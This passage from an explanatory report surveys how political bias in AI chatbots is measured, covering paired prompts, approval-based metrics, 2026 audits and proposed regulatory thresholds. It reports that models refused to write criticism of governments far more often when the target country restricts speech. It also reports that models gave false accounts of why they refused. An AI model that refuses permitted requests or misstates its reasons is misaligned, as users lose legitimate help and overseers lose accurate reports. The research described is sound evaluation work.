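Disclosure shouldn't excuse slant in a product that people use for neutral information. Warnings did little to protect people in the co-writing experiments, so a label saying "this assistant may lean left" would leave most of the slant's influence on users intact.

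Refusals can also need an explanation. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, recommends that AI companies tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer, and name the country concerned. The developer should write these notices itself, since the Board warns that a model's account of its own refusal is unreliable. In the Board's tests, some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised Donald Trump or King Charles when asked.

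### Five angles on one topic

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political angles each, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. For voter photo ID, the two extremes might be "Why are Republicans using racist ID laws to steal elections?" and "Why would Democrats fight photo ID unless they plan to cheat?" A good assistant may match the user's tone, but its facts and coverage of each side should stay the same.

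A version of GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully without being asked to
- refusing without a good reason

OpenAI's models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal questions produced the most bias. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Those scores are hard to judge because even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero.

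OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that under 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses had nothing to do with politics. If about 3 percent were political, as in the collections of conversations that *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* examined, up to one political answer in 300 could have shown signs of bias, which is still a low rate but about thirty times the published one.

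The test excludes anything that depends on web search. For example, it would not cover an answer on photo ID that drew on ten web pages, nine of them from opponents.

### Mirror-image requests

A paired-prompt test works best for requests to argue one side. For example, the tester asks for a speech in favour of photo ID and, in a separate chat, for a speech against it, then compares the two responses for depth, strength of argument and willingness to help. Anthropic's November 2025 version used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with a Claude model as the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

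Newer figures on mirrored requests come from Sweden. Before the election of September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and social media captions. They put each combination to six models in three forms: one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. That came to 148,302 requests in Swedish. This is how often the models took the side they were given:

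| Model | Argued for the proposal when asked | Argued against it when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.6% | 98.9% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 99.3% |
| GPT Chat Latest | 83.3% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.9% | 97.5% |

All six models were more willing to argue against a proposal than for it. The list included proposals from both left and right, so this isn't a left-right lean. But many of the proposals would change the law, so the models may have been slightly more helpful to people defending the way things are. A test that only compared left with right would miss this.

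The Swedish figures record whether a model took the requested side, not how well it argued. Anthropic's test does compare quality, but a high score can still mislead. Two equally weak speeches count as even-handed. Two refusals would too, unless the tester counts refusals separately, as Anthropic does. The two sides of a dispute also don't always have equally good evidence. If a campaigner asks for a speech saying that impostors are common, the assistant should correct the claim, but a grader who looks only for symmetry might mark it down for adding a caveat to only one speech.

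### Maximum equal approval

For contested questions, Stray and colleagues leave the verdict to people on both sides of the issue. Take a question x and a possible answer y. Let s₁(x, y) be the average approval that the answer gets from one side, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s₂(x, y) the approval it gets from the other. Some answers can be beaten outright, because another answer pleases one side more and the other side at least as much. The answers that remain after removing these form a set called the Pareto frontier, P(x). The maximum equal approval (MEA) answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

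MEA(x) = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, over all answers y in P(x)

"Arg min" means the answer for which the quantity is smallest. The approval rates in the following table are invented to show how the formula works:

| Answer to "Should voters have to show photo ID?" | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mostly about voters who lack documents | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.26 | Yes |
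| B. The strongest case for each side | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C. A polite refusal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | No |

Answer B is the maximum equal approval answer. The refusal has the smallest gap, but both sides prefer A and B to it, so it is not on the frontier. Answer A is on the frontier because opponents of photo ID prefer it to B, but its gap is much larger than B's.

Real ratings showed a similar pattern. Grok's default answers received nearly equal average ratings from conservatives (0.60) and liberals (0.61), yet they reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph met the full criterion on 12 issues, far more than any other kind of answer.

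To get these figures, Stray and colleagues adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts and collected eight answers to each, including one default answer from each of five models. Every participant gave their position on four issues, read one answer on each and rated it on seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair". The dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people. The seven ratings from one reading are closely related, so they provide less evidence than seven independent ratings would. There were 29,736 readings, or about 19 for each of the 1,600 answers, which is plenty for comparing models across many questions but too few to judge a single answer.

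Photo ID wasn't one of the 20 issues. Adding it would require a survey question that divides people into sides, and "Should voters have to show photo ID?" would put Democrats who accept voter ID but object to a narrow list of documents on the same side as the bill's sponsors. Stray and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead find the main positions by grouping people's actual opinions. If an answer had room for three positions, any like-minded third of the population would be sure to have its view represented.

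That would be a fair way to divide space between values, but not to settle facts. Stray and colleagues expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers toward accuracy, but they haven't tested this. Until someone does, a tester should check the facts first and count approval only for answers that pass.

### What the 2026 audits found

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked the models behind the main chatbots more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that a journalist then marked which side's arguments appeared in each answer. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57 percent and only left-leaning arguments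 in 43 percent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave only the left's arguments more often than only the right's.

Anthropic objected that people don't normally use Claude this way and that it usually has more room for context. The word limit is a weakness, but a short answer can still be balanced. This answer on photo ID takes 29 words: "Supporters say photo ID protects elections and public trust. Opponents say it burdens citizens without documents. In-person fraud is rare, and most studies find the laws barely change turnout." The Post's test shows which arguments a model drops first when space is short, which is more useful to know about a voice assistant than about a full-length chat.

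The Swedish researchers reached a milder verdict. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) identifies Grok as the exception. Bruinsma and colleagues measured a model's position on an issue by averaging the scores of the texts it wrote in response to neutral requests. Scores ranged from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). On a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts scoring +2, one scoring +1, 25 scoring 0, 17 scoring −1 and 20 scoring −2, and refused three times. Its 74 texts averaged −0.46, compared with +0.83 for the other five models. Grok's texts also gave much more support than the other models' texts to making health and education staff report undocumented migrants.

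Bruinsma and colleagues then measured how far each model was from the eight parties in parliament. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but the differences between parties could be due to chance. The measure also favours moderate parties. Each party's position counts as 1 or 2 points for or against a proposal, depending on how strongly the party feels. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, so it would appear closest to whichever party gave the mildest answers.

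Another weakness is the wording of the "neutral" requests. One example asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is a request for one side. This may partly explain why no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. A language model did all the scoring, and the researchers haven't finished checking its scores against human judgement.

*Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reaches a harsher conclusion. The researchers collected their data in February and March, so older models may explain some of the difference. Their research brief also covers who ChatGPT would vote for, but a model can favour a party when forced to choose and still write a balanced essay.

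Wilde and colleagues put 3,135 prompts to four models in May 2026, with web search available:

| Model | Answers that passed on neutrality | Direction of the failures that leaned | Answers with no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 left for each one right | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 left for each one right | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 left for each one right | 91.1% |
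| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 right for each one left | 57.1% |

Claude's ratio covers only the failures with a clear direction, and more than four fifths of its answers passed, so the ratio doesn't mean that thirteen out of fourteen of its answers lean left. The last column penalises long answers. Grok's claims were false slightly less often than Claude's (3.6 percent against 4.3 percent), but Grok made more claims per answer, so more of its answers contained at least one error.

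An AI judge applied the neutrality rules and scored 0.86 on F1 when compared with experts' verdicts, well above Forum AI's target of 0.70. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a judge misses failures and when it flags failures that aren't there. The judge ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which is closely related to one of the models being tested, so repeating the test with a judge from another company would be worthwhile.

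Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a much worse headline figure from the same research, with 90 percent of answers about elections failing on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 percent contained a factual error, so more than half of all answers must have failed only on bias or sources. An accurate, balanced answer on photo ID that cited a poor website could count as a failure, just like an answer that invented a statistic.

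### Refusals to criticise governments

The Oversight Board tested ten models for a slant that has little to do with left and right. It asked them for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders, among other things. The models refused 14 percent of these requests when the target was a country that permits such criticism and 34 percent when it was a country that restricts it. Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*, lists Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States in the first group, and Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey in the second. The requests came from an Australian internet address, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the user.

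The Board can't say why this happened. A developer may have set a rule, or training on text written under censorship may have made the models cautious. The responses may also have been meant to protect protesters, since they often cited safety and legal risks when advising against protest. The test used only seven questions, and the two groups of countries differ in more than their speech laws. Still, a 20-point gap is large enough to justify asking every developer for refusal rates by country.

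In the Swedish study, under 1 percent of the texts were refusals. An auditor who looked only at Swedish policy would have concluded that refusals were hardly a problem.

An assistant's answer can also depend on the language of the question. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study in *Nature*, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. The answer in English was that China isn't generally considered one, while the answer in Chinese was that it depends on the definition. American voters read about photo ID in Spanish, Chinese and other languages, so testing only in English could miss a slant that affects some of them.

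### Why the verdicts differ

OpenAI's models were in most of these tests, and the results range from nearly objective to heavily slanted:

| Test | Model | What the testers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Five faults, graded by another model | Little or no bias on neutral questions |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | GPT Chat Latest | Stance in Swedish writing tasks | Mostly neutral texts on 77 of 107 issues |
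| Wilde and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Experts' rules for each type of prompt | 74.8% passed |
| Stray and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Approval from each side | 0.72 from liberals, 0.60 from conservatives |
| Schaul | The model behind ChatGPT in June 2026 | Whose arguments fit into 30 words | 80% gave only the left's |

The results probably differ mainly because the tests measure different things, not because the models differ, since all but GPT-5 were in use within a few months of each other. An answer on photo ID could mention both sides and pass the Post's check, but still annoy supporters by stating their case grudgingly, which would lower its approval ratings. Another could satisfy both sides but fail Forum AI's rules because it treated a weak claim as equal to a strong one.

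The political centre also differs between countries. An answer in favour of public health insurance counts as left-wing in the United States but would hardly count as a political position in Sweden. A model can also look neutral on average because it leans in different directions on different issues. Grok's overall gap in approval between liberals and conservatives was close to zero, although its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation.

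The test should therefore depend on the type of request. Accuracy checks suit facts and summaries, approval ratings suit contested questions and neutral drafts, and mirror-image requests suit advocacy. OpenAI's five angles are a useful addition to any of these tests, because users don't always ask politely.

### Running the same test on a search page and an encyclopedia article

None of these neutrality scores covers an encyclopedia article or an ordinary page of search results. Without such a comparison, nobody can say whether a limit for assistants is higher than what other sources achieve. Approval ratings offer the best common measure, because people can rate any text. For photo ID, the comparison could work like this:

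1. Collect the material. Save 50 answers from the assistant, using new accounts and different wordings of the question, and 50 results pages from different places. Save the current encyclopedia article and a few older versions.
2. Recruit supporters and opponents of photo ID, and assign each person at random to one tool.
3. Give everyone the same five minutes. People with the results page can open any links they like, since nobody learns much from the links alone.
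4. Ask everyone how far they approve of what they read as an account of the issue, and calculate the gap between the two sides for each tool.
5. Count the arguments. Have an advocate from each side list their five most important points, and record how many of them each reader came across.

The fifth step guards against a source that both sides like because it says very little. The time limit deals with length, which had a large effect on the comparison of Wikipedia with *Britannica*. Some people will rate anything from Wikipedia or ChatGPT by its name, so it would also be sensible to remove logos from the article and the answer, though a search results page is harder to disguise.

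Testers can also use mirror-image requests on a search engine, by searching for "reasons to require photo ID" and "reasons not to require photo ID" and comparing the quality of the top pages. An encyclopedia doesn't take requests, so the nearest equivalent is to compare articles on matching subjects, as the audit of Grokipedia did with politicians from different parties. Because encyclopedias don't write advocacy on request, it makes no sense to call an assistant's standard for speeches higher or lower than Wikipedia's.

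Suppose, using invented figures, that the gap in approval were 0.05 for the encyclopedia article and 0.08 for the results page. A limit of 0.05 would hold the assistant to the encyclopedia's level, which is stricter than the search engine's. A limit of 0.025 would be stricter than both.

### Setting the threshold

A limit that strict would take a lot of raters to enforce. If individual ratings vary by about 0.3 around their average, a test with 1,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents measures an assistant's gap to within about 0.026. An assistant with no slant could therefore exceed a limit of 0.025 by chance. To compare the gaps of two tools to within 0.02, a tester would need about 3,500 people on each side for each tool. A limit of 0.05 is more practical for a single contested question.

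A limit on the gap needs to be paired with a minimum level of approval, or developers could pass with answers that both sides dislike. For every issue, including abortion, Stray and colleagues found at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, so 0.60 is a demanding but realistic minimum. Most of the default answers they tested came close to or exceeded that level on average, but failed because their gaps were too large.

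Other classes need their own limits. For facts, a standard might require that when the assistant is asked about in-person voter fraud in 100 different wordings, it says the fraud is rare at least 98 times. For advocacy, it might require that readers who don't know the purpose of the test give the speeches for and against photo ID quality ratings within a stated margin of each other. It should also cap the difference in refusal rates between the two sides. These numbers are starting points, and a regulator would need a trial run before attaching penalties to them.

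Every limit should apply to each issue as well as to the average, so that a lean to the right on immigration can't cancel out a lean to the left on abortion. Testers should also report accuracy, neutrality and sources separately, because a buyer who sees only "failed 90 percent of the time" can't tell whether to ask the developer for more accurate answers or better sources.

### Testing again after updates

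A pass applies to one version of a product on one date. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded the exact name and date of every model they used, because some names that developers offer, such as "latest", point to different models over time. A standard should require a new test whenever the developer changes the model, the system prompt or the way the assistant searches the web. It should also require tests at fixed intervals, since outsiders don't always hear about changes.

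Developers could learn to pass a test whose questions never change. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* aims to keep about 65 percent of the questions from round to round, so that scores remain comparable, and to replace the rest as the news changes. Forum AI doesn't publish its questions, to stop developers from training for them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. As a compromise, a public standard could keep its current questions secret and publish each one when it is retired.

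Testers should keep every answer in full. Google and OpenAI told the Washington Post that they couldn't reproduce its results, but the newspaper had published its code and run each question repeatedly. A regulator that wants to withhold payment over slanted answers on photo ID will need at least that much evidence.

At least some of the tests should be run in the app, with accounts that have a history. The Swedish researchers sent each request on its own and plan to study longer conversations next. A tester could spend a month using one account to get help with speeches in favour of voter photo ID laws and another to get help with speeches against them, then ask from both accounts whether such laws reduce turnout. The two answers may be worded differently but should report the same findings.
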